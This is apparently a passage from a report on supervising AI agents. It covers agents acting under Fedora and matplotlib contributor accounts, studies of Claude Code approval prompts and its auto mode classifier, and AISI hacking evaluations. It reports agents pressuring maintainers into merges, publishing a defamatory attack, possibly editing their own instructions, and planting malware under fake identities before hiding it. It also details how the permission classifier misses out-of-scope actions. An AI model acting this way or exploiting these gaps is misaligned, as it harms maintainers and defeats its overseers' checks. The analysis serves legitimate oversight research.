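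Bhardwaj and colleagues found that such mistakes are easy to make. In their own catalogue of agent tasks, 47 automatic checks could be passed by deleting what they were supposed to inspect. All 47 were in released code that had passed review. Another check, meant to catch invented legal citations, missed any that weren't in a format it was programmed to recognize. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but they accepted 23.3% when the researchers damaged the results in new ways.

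The agent also must not be able to change the check. Ash had unrestricted access to its machine and could have edited any checking script stored there, whether or not it meant to cheat. Some instructions have no automatic check. A program can confirm that an agent answered an email exactly once, but someone has to read at least a sample of the replies to know whether they were appropriate.

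## Fedora and matplotlib: agents acting under contributor accounts

In 2026, volunteers at two open-source projects, Fedora and matplotlib, checked the work of agents they had not set up. Fedora is a free version of the Linux operating system. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Both projects accept pull requests from strangers.

### A long-standing account in Fedora

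On 27 May, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote to a contributor and copied two of the project's mailing lists. Williamson had concluded that someone was using the contributor's account to run an agent in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker. Another developer, Yanko Kaneti, had spotted the activity first, according to *The Risk Isn't Rogue AI. It's Plausible AI*.

The agent had assigned dozens of bugs to the account, although the account's owner did not maintain the affected software and could not have fixed them in Fedora. It closed some bugs as soon as it had sent a proposed fix to the upstream project, which writes the software that Fedora packages, while Fedora's users still had the faulty version. It closed others as "not a bug", sometimes with a comment that only repeated the report. In one case it told a user that the fault was definitely in the firmware and recommended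 installing a driver, which Williamson considered difficult and potentially harmful.

The agent also sent code to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora and several other versions of Linux. It described one pull request as a fix for a bug that made installation fail. According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a report by the Linux news site LWN, the patch instead preserved an option that users can pass to the kernel, the core of Linux, and this seemed unrelated to the bug. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with justifications that, Williamson wrote, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

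Two of the agent's pull requests were released in Anaconda 45.5 on 26 May, the day before Williamson's message. The Anaconda team had reversed the changes in its source code by 28 May, and *An AI agent submitted code to Fedora* (2026) gives 2 June as the release date of version 45.6, which omitted them. The patch was probably useless rather than dangerous. Eric Sandeen, another developer in the Williamson thread, took a quick look at the kernel's code and found that the setting in question was already the default.

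### Who ran the Fedora agent?

Later on 27 May, the account holder replied that someone had stolen his credentials and that the agent's actions were not his. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, treats the theft as fact in *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. Williamson was less sure and listed three possibilities: the account holder was telling the truth, he had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled his email and had written the reply.

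The reply said that the account holder had regained access to his GitHub account, but the account it named as his official one was an hour old. Williamson also thought that the recent emails didn't read like his earlier ones and might be the work of a language model. That is weak evidence of a theft, because plenty of people use a model to polish an email, especially in a second language. The account's activity in Bugzilla goes back to at least 2016 and looked normal until 7 April 2026, when somebody changed the severity and priority of a bug for no clear reason. That history fits a theft, but it also fits an owner who had just started using an agent.

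Nobody has published the agent's transcript or instructions, and the model it used is unknown. The account that submitted the Anaconda patches is disabled, and GitHub now shows it as "ghost", its label for deleted users, which makes the agent's activity there hard to trace. Williamson found nothing "outright malicious" in the actions he reviewed.

### The matplotlib agent

The matplotlib case happened three months earlier. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, describes it in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had found a small way to make the library faster and written it up as a "good first issue", a task set aside for people new to the project. Shambaugh says he spent longer describing the change and measuring its benefit than he would have spent making it himself, because he wanted to give a beginner something to learn from.

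The code came from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which was ten days old according to Longterm Wiki. The account's website presented it as an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, and it ran on OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the pull request because Matplotlib requires a human who can show they understand any new code.

Willison noted at the time that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had just published. In the post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and used personal details it had found online alongside others it had made up. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

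About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its post rather than his account. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew the article. Shambaugh called the agent's post defamatory on his blog, but by March he had softened this, telling Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he did not consider it libellous because the false parts were not seriously damaging. He was more worried about readers who believed it, and about people using agents to harass others on a large scale.

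### What the operator had said and seen

The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the post. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, they call the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests, and to set up scheduled jobs that checked GitHub for replies. They had also told it to blog about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

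The agent's personality came from a file called SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. Nothing in the file mentioned attacking people who rejected the agent's code. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written some of the instructions it was following.

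The statement doesn't specify how often the operator checked on the agent. It describes very little supervision and "five to ten word replies", with messages such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent had been consulting the operator about at least some of its replies, and the operator told it to stop.

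The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. Their statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this comes between two denials and is almost certainly missing a "not". The Decoder also reports the statement as a denial. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". They kept the agent running for six days after the post.

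GitHub's records support part of this. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours into that period. Nobody could have steered it the whole time, but an operator could have ordered the post in a minute. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Those odds seem reasonable. The operator's messages to the agent would probably settle the question, but the operator has published only a few of them.

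### Borrowed trust and unpaid checking

Like most external services, Bugzilla can't tell who or what is using an account. The Fedora contributor had a legitimate history of ten years, and his account belonged to groups that could reassign and close bugs. Whoever controlled the agent got those permissions by logging in. The account's history probably also made the first strange changes look less suspicious than if they had come from an unknown account.

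Inherited trust does not explain the Anaconda patches, however, because they came through a separate GitHub account. Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, wrote that the team had taken the account's owner for an eager new contributor. The replies were "a bit weird, but still plausible", and they answered the reviewers' questions. The matplotlib agent could not rely on a person's reputation either. Both agents benefited from the good faith that reviewers show to strangers, assuming that someone who submits code has spent time on it and will be embarrassed if it is wrong. The Context (2026) argues that sending work back for changes is effective only because people fear rejection and damage to their reputation. An agent can write another rebuttal in seconds, but a maintainer has to spend time reading each one.

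Like the DN42 volunteers, those maintainers had not agreed to supervise anyone's agent. Williamson went through everything the account had done in Bugzilla that year, corrected the affected bugs and posted warnings on the related pull requests. At ten minutes each, three dozen bugs would take six hours. A second GitHub account that he linked to the agent had sent code to openSUSE, another version of Linux, and to LXQt, a desktop program, so people on those projects had to check it too.

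The possibility of an attack adds to this work. In 2024, developers discovered a back door in XZ, a widely used compression tool, planted by a contributor who had spent more than two years earning the maintainers' trust. Kolman did not claim the Fedora agent was preparing a similar attack, but he pointed out that one might have looked much the same. Maintainers therefore can't ignore a useless patch they have merged, even if it is harmless.

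### Why outsiders noticed first

An agent's mistakes reach other people directly, while its operator sees only what the agent reports or what they decide to look up. A user whose bug report has been closed can see that the problem remains, and a maintainer has to respond to a bad patch. MJ Rathbun's operator could have read the attack on the agent's blog as soon as it appeared, but apparently learned of it only when the agent reported the reaction.

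Outsiders could also recognise the errors more easily. Under Fedora's rules, a bug stays open until a fix has reached users. An operator who didn't know this could have seen a long list of closed bugs and thought the agent was doing well.

Even so, Fedora took a while to notice. The first unexplained change was on 7 April, and the reassignments began on 12 May, 15 days before Williamson's message. The account's owner might have noticed sooner, because Bugzilla normally emails the person assigned to a bug when someone comments on it. Either he missed those emails, someone else controlled his mailbox, or he knew about the agent.

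### Which rules would have helped?

Project rules have to cover both a thief running an agent from someone else's account and an account owner who set up an agent and isn't paying attention to it. Nobody knows which happened in Fedora, but the matplotlib agent's operator admits to setting up the agent and not paying attention.

It's FOSS reports that under Fedora's policy on AI-assisted contributions, approved in 2025, human contributors are fully accountable and should be open about using AI. Someone who steals a contributor's account will ignore the policy, and the contributor can't be held responsible for what the thief submits. An owner who isn't watching their agent can still comply if the agent identifies itself as AI. MJ Rathbun did, which helped Shambaugh reject its code quickly, but Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky.

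Matplotlib's rule effectively bans unattended agents, and it kept the agent's code out. It also led to the attack, because the agent treated the rule as discrimination. A ban does not help maintainers identify an agent that uses a stolen account and writes plausible replies. One maintainer who bans AI contributions, quoted by The Context, admits that this works only while such contributions are few enough that "I have time to talk at length".

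**Two-factor login** asks for a code or a hardware key as well as a password. After the XZ attack, Fedora recommended it to its most trusted packagers but did not require it, and in June developers argued in the Williamson thread about making it compulsory. A second factor stops many thieves who have only a password, but it probably would not have stopped this agent. Bugzilla has a separate login that may not support it, and the patches came through GitHub, which has required it since 2023 according to Daniel Berrangé, one of the developers. It also doesn't help when an inattentive owner logs in properly and then leaves the agent to work. Two developers in the thread described scripts that retrieve their login codes or renew their session automatically, and an agent on the same computer could presumably use these too. Williamson still wanted the requirement, even with clumsy tools, because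 a thief with a packager's account could send malware to Fedora's users.

**Labelled agent accounts** would let a project send agents' work to a separate queue, limit how much they submit and contact their operators. Shambaugh wants platforms to be able to trace each agent to an owner. MJ Rathbun was informally labelled as an agent, but no one outside could reach its owner to ask them to stop it. With a verified contact, Shambaugh could have asked on the first day, though only after the post was up. Someone using a stolen account would leave the label off. Tracing owners also threatens the privacy of volunteers who use pseudonyms, unless the platform keeps their names confidential.

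A project could allow a new account only one open pull request until maintainers accept a contribution from it. The ten-year-old Bugzilla account would have been exempt, but the limit might have slowed the apparent newcomer who sent patches to Anaconda. It would not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, which followed a single pull request. One reader in a Hacker News discussion started by tanelpoder suggested a refundable fee of $5 per pull request. That would make mass submissions expensive, but it would also put off students, and someone already paying to run an agent might not mind.

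Restricting actions would have worked better in both situations. Williamson asked that the agent not assign bugs, change their status or post confident advice without human review. An inattentive owner could forget that request, but Bugzilla could enforce part of it by blocking the assignment of bugs to anyone who cannot change the affected package. Anaconda could require a test that fails without the patch and passes with it. The agent's unrelated patch should not have met that requirement, however well the agent argued for it, although some hardware faults are hard to reproduce. Such rules also hinder helpful volunteers. They apply only inside the project, and matplotlib had no control over what the agent published on its own blog.

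### The case for accepting agents' work

Open-source projects have many more small bugs than people willing to fix them, and a correct fix is useful whoever wrote it. Several upstream projects accepted code from the Fedora agent, though they had to review it again after Williamson's warnings. Shambaugh sees a lot of potential in agents, and wrote his reply to MJ Rathbun partly to help future agents contribute well. A ban also gives careful operators a reason to hide their use of AI, and maintainers then lose the information that helped him.

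The most important consideration is whether checking an agent's patch takes less work than writing one. An agent's patch could not have saved work on the matplotlib task, because the maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to include and the exercise was meant to teach a person. Projects could mark suitable bugs as open to agents and require an operator who has read the patch and will answer questions about it. Better models will presumably produce fewer bad patches, but maintainers who can't tell in advance which ones are bad will still have to check them all.

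Maintainers can also run agents themselves. Shambaugh told Weiss that AI had made the matplotlib team's own work faster but still needed an expert to guide it. When maintainers run an agent, they choose the task, know what a good answer looks like and can stop the agent when they have no time to check the results.

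## Do approval prompts work? Claude Code and a test with 1,053 people

The volunteers at Fedora and matplotlib ended up checking agents' work because nobody else had. A permission prompt is supposed to prevent this by making the operator review an action before it happens. Much of the evidence on how people answer these prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked most users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic can study millions of interactions, which outside researchers cannot, but it also sells the product.

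### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These figures cover interactive sessions and leave out scripts and scheduled jobs that run unattended.

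Experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

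Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now watch and step in instead of approving each step. The rise in interruptions supports this, although Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. But stepping in requires someone to be there, and it works best on mistakes that develop slowly, such as a rewrite that heads in the wrong direction. It would not have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

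People seem to supervise agents less as tasks get harder. In programs that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the calls and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules covered anything run through Python or a similar language. Such a rule allows almost any action, because a Python program can delete files or contact a server.

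### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives an approval rate of 93% and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The August report suggests that a rate as high as 97% means many users approve by reflex.

The rate alone is weak evidence of that. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97 of them. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, labels that option "No, keep planning". The 39% shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but they have much less reason to send back a routine command.

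Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. That is risky because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents. The sample was small and not representative. The real share could well be higher, because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

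Browser makers have long had a similar problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners answer permission requests, cites research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings they see repeatedly. It also points out that an agent's prompts demand more judgement. The agent picks its commands as the task unfolds, so the developer has to work out what each one would do and whether it belongs to the task.

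### One dangerous command among the safe ones

For the August report, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people read permission prompts. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

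Auto mode, which uses a language model to automatically allow or block actions, checked the same commands. The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode caught it in 937 (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a tester review the 116 commands that auto mode let through would have helped little. The testers caught only six of them, which would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, probably because the allowed commands looked more ordinary to people.

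Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but it could also have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, though, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Showing people fewer prompts might keep the share who don't approve it closer to the early 17%, but that was still a very poor result in this experiment.

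### What the testers had at stake

The testers worked in a practice environment where no customers depended on the files, and someone who thought the machine was disposable could sensibly approve a command that wiped it. They also hadn't built the project, so they may not have known which folders mattered. Developers would probably look more carefully at commands that could delete their own work and catch more than 13.6%, but the study can't show how many more.

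The test should also have been easier than real work because people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these commands were obviously dangerous. In real work, a harmful command can look routine. For example, the one at PocketOS did not mention production.

The choice of commands also affects auto mode's score. Its instructions list many dangerous actions, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or overwriting a repository's history. If the test used similar actions, the 89% measures how well auto mode recognises listed dangers and may not apply to unlisted ones. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the testers' safe commands auto mode would have blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

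Anthropic commissioned the experiment and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so an outside replication would be valuable. But auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed, and a gap that large is unlikely to reverse for similar commands. The software developer Simon Willison, who has often criticised the security of AI agents, accepted the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

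### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes auto mode as a safer alternative for users who turn off approval prompts to leave a long task running.

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent finds a dozen in the team's shared repository and prepares a command to delete them. According to the documentation, Claude Code then goes through roughly these steps:

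1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the command run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands.
2. It allows most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including this deletion, to a second language model called the classifier, which by default is Claude Sonnet 5.

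The classifier, instructed to block when in doubt, first gives a quick yes or no. An action that passes runs immediately. If the classifier flags an action, it processes the same material again and reasons before deciding.

Anthropic tested an early version of this process on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions. The quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the quick stage alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

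The classifier should block the branch deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic lists a nearly identical case among the incidents that led it to build auto mode. In another incident, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other keys.

The classifier bases its decision on the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain text written to mislead the classifier. But this means that if the agent looks up a list of computing jobs and cancels one by its number, the classifier can't check the list to see whose job it was.

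The classifier should also enforce limits that the user states in the conversation. If the user writes "don't push", it should block pushes to the shared repository until the user lifts the restriction. But it has to find that instruction in the conversation every time, and Anthropic warns that context compaction can remove it. Summer Yue blamed this problem for her emptied inbox. A deny rule is safer for anything that must never happen, because Claude Code stores it outside the conversation.

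### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An unattended run then waits until the user responds.

A run started by a script may have no one to approve its actions. Anthropic originally ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. An overnight job can continue after several mistaken blocks, but an agent that keeps trying to do the wrong thing also gets more chances.

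The difference matters because even a low miss rate per action can make a miss likely over a long run. If an agent made ten dangerous attempts, each with an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 69% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since the same command will usually get the same answer, and most runs contain no dangerous attempts. But an operator planning an unattended run should still consider the chance that anything gets through during the whole run, which the 89% figure does not measure. A monitor that follows the whole run, like those in the security evaluations, can look for problems that build up over many actions.

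In recent versions of Claude Code, a scripted run starts in manual mode unless the operator chooses another mode, such as auto mode. In manual mode, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the operator has set up a way to approve it. It also denies an action if the classifier fails to return an answer. Both defaults are sensible for an unattended run, but a job may get nothing done overnight if its operator forgot to allow one routine command.

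### Harm in real sessions

The August report also compares manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions in real use. It covers Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, rated 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

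Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because both cover only sessions that the safety systems had flagged as worrying. The gap between them could also reflect how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose that both modes had the same number of sessions and that 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. That could happen if, for instance, the systems also flagged sessions for dangerous attempts that auto mode had already blocked.

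Users had also chosen their own mode, and some kept manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's website, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review them well, because more of those sessions involve something valuable.

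The comparison is therefore consistent with auto mode being safer but adds little to the experiment. Anthropic could have avoided the second problem by changing the default for a random half of its users first and comparing all sessions in the two groups.

### An ordinary command on the wrong target

A command that looks routine can still do damage, for example by cancelling a colleague's computing job. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested auto mode on requests where this kind of mistake is easy to make. They call their set of tests AmPermBench.

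It contains 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. The requests vary in how specific their wording is, how many items it might cover and how important the systems are. One version asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also has a similar job the agent must leave alone. An answer key lists the items the agent may change.

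In April 2026, Ji and colleagues ran the requests in Claude Code with auto mode on and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the answer key. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely without any checks and only 32.8% with auto mode.

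The classifier never received 51 of the 115 changes that auto mode wrongly allowed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that listed the test system's jobs or stored objects. Auto mode lets agents edit project files without a check, because developers can normally review and undo such edits through the repository's history. But restoring the file may not bring back a job that has already stopped. Excluding these edits, the classifier missed 64 of 91 changes, or 70%.

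That is still far above the 11% in Anthropic's experiment, mainly because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most commands in AmPermBench would have been fine on a different target. The classifier could identify a cancellation command but often lacked the information to tell whether the user had authorised that cancellation. Anthropic had already noticed a related weakness in its own 52 cases. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission.

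Ji and colleagues say their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately wrote requests near the limit of what the user had allowed. The 81% also does not show that permission prompts would have worked better, since the benchmark had no human reviewers. Someone who works on the system every day might recognise a colleague's job by its name, but a paid tester would probably not know whose it was. Neither study compares auto mode with a developer who knows the project, which is the comparison most users need.

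### What has changed since April

Auto mode now has more rules, and some cover cases similar to those in AmPermBench. For example, it should block commands on a shared cluster that affect more than the item the user named, such as a broad selection that includes other people's jobs. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. But most edits in the project folder still skip the classifier, so the gap that Ji and colleagues found there remains.

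In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran the 128 requests with newer versions of Claude Code and with OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions it received, a miss rate of 54%. The equivalent checks in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80%, so the weakness isn't specific to Anthropic.

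Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached the classifier, so their Claude Code result should be compared with the 70% from April. With only 24 actions, the fall from 70% to 54% could easily be chance. When the researchers sent the same 24 actions through the classifier again, it missed 10 in one round and 16 in another. The agent, now Claude Sonnet 5.5, also attempted far fewer out-of-scope actions. That change is clearer, though the two studies counted actions slightly differently.

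The rerun also raises the question of whether all these approvals were mistakes. Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies the limits in each request. But Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In the vaguest version, for example, the user asks about "the stale jobs" without writing "my", but the answer key permits only the user's own jobs, so a human assistant could misread the request too.

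Even so, it is reasonable to count these approvals as failures. A careful assistant who was unsure whose jobs to cancel would ask, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. But auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This saves time on most tasks but is risky on a request like this one.

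The most effective remedy was to state the limits in each request. Yang and colleagues named, for example, the environment, owner and component whose files the agent could delete. On the same 24 actions, the classifier in Claude Code then missed two instead of 16. It also blocked 2% of permitted actions, down from 42%. When all three agents restarted the tasks with these statements, none attempted an out-of-scope action in a total of 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

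Those results are close to a best case, because the researchers took the statements from the answer key. A real user will forget some limits and get others wrong, and the researchers did not test incomplete statements. But a sentence about whose files the agent may delete takes seconds to write, and the user can also put it in the project's standing instructions, which the classifier reads.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5, the number of misses fell from 10 to 1. However, Opus 5.5 had refused every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

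Claude Code hides the results of the agent's own lookups from its classifier. These results were useful only when the limits were clear. A list of owners, for example, helps only if the limits make clear that ownership matters. In a separate comparison of nine models on job cancellations, the miss rate with clear limits was 60% without lookup results and 4% with them. This suggests that hiding tool results makes honest mistakes harder to catch, although showing the results would expose the classifier to any hostile text they contain.

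| Test of auto mode | What it had to catch | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees, early version | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's experiment, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not given |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 changes to the wrong targets | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, without file edits | 91 changes to the wrong targets | 70% | 32% |
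| Yang and colleagues, November | 24 actions on the wrong targets | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | the same 24 actions | 8% | 2% |

Anthropic has also had outside companies test auto mode against deliberate attacks. The classifier missed 12% of staged attacks at first, and 7% after changes based on those results. In another company's tests, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through material it read succeeded against any of three current Claude models. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

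### Choosing what to ask a person

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August and has since extended it to other users. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed make similar exceptions. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all coding but checks each comment on a colleague's code before it goes out. A prompt before publication would have given MJ Rathbun's operator a chance to stop the post about Scott Shambaugh.

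This is probably a better use of people's attention than a prompt for every command, because they see fewer prompts and know more about the subject. But no one has tested whether people given only a few important prompts read them properly, and the testers' 17% early in a session is a reason for doubt. A prompt that names the database in plain words and says how many customers use it might work better than one that shows only the command.

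An operator who is asleep can't answer a prompt, even one reserved for rare, important actions. Zhou described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. An unattended run suits auto mode best when its results, like these pull requests, can wait for review. If the task includes a step that takes effect before anyone can review it and can't be undone, the operator can block that step with a deny rule and carry it out in the morning.

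## The AISI and OpenAI evaluations: agents noticed only after they had acted

Auto mode checks an action before it runs. In July 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models for dangerous abilities, were testing how well AI models can hack. Both ran agents for days without any such check, and some of the agents attacked outsiders. Both organisations employ people to look for this kind of behaviour, but they noticed it only after the agents had acted.

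### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a way in and retrieve, for example, a piece of protected data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's incident report, published in August 2026, between 25 and 28 July agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet directed at real people and organisations.

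Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

The ranges understate the uncertainty because the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The lack of incidents among the other models could also be due to chance. If each had about nine runs, a model as prone to this as Mythos 5 would have had no incidents about one time in eight.

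Most of the 17 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. Willison describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of the agent's run. The agent found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It wrote to both maintainers under invented names and used a second account to vouch for the change. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The Fedora agent had worn a maintainer down with arguments. This agent used a fake reviewer as well, but the project's maintainer refused the change.

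AISI is not sure whether the agent understood that these were real people. Its analysis so far gives a mixed picture.

### What made it possible

AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full capabilities. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits. AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, according to Out-Law, a legal news service, which cites the technical report.

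The faulty prompt cannot fully explain this behavior, because some agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed. The missing prohibition may have mattered more, but AISI had assumed that models with safety training did not need one. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the disabled filters.

The open connection was the only one of these conditions that was necessary, because an agent on a closed network could not have emailed a maintainer, even with a faulty prompt and no filters. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider that judgement quickly enough.

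### An alarm after three days

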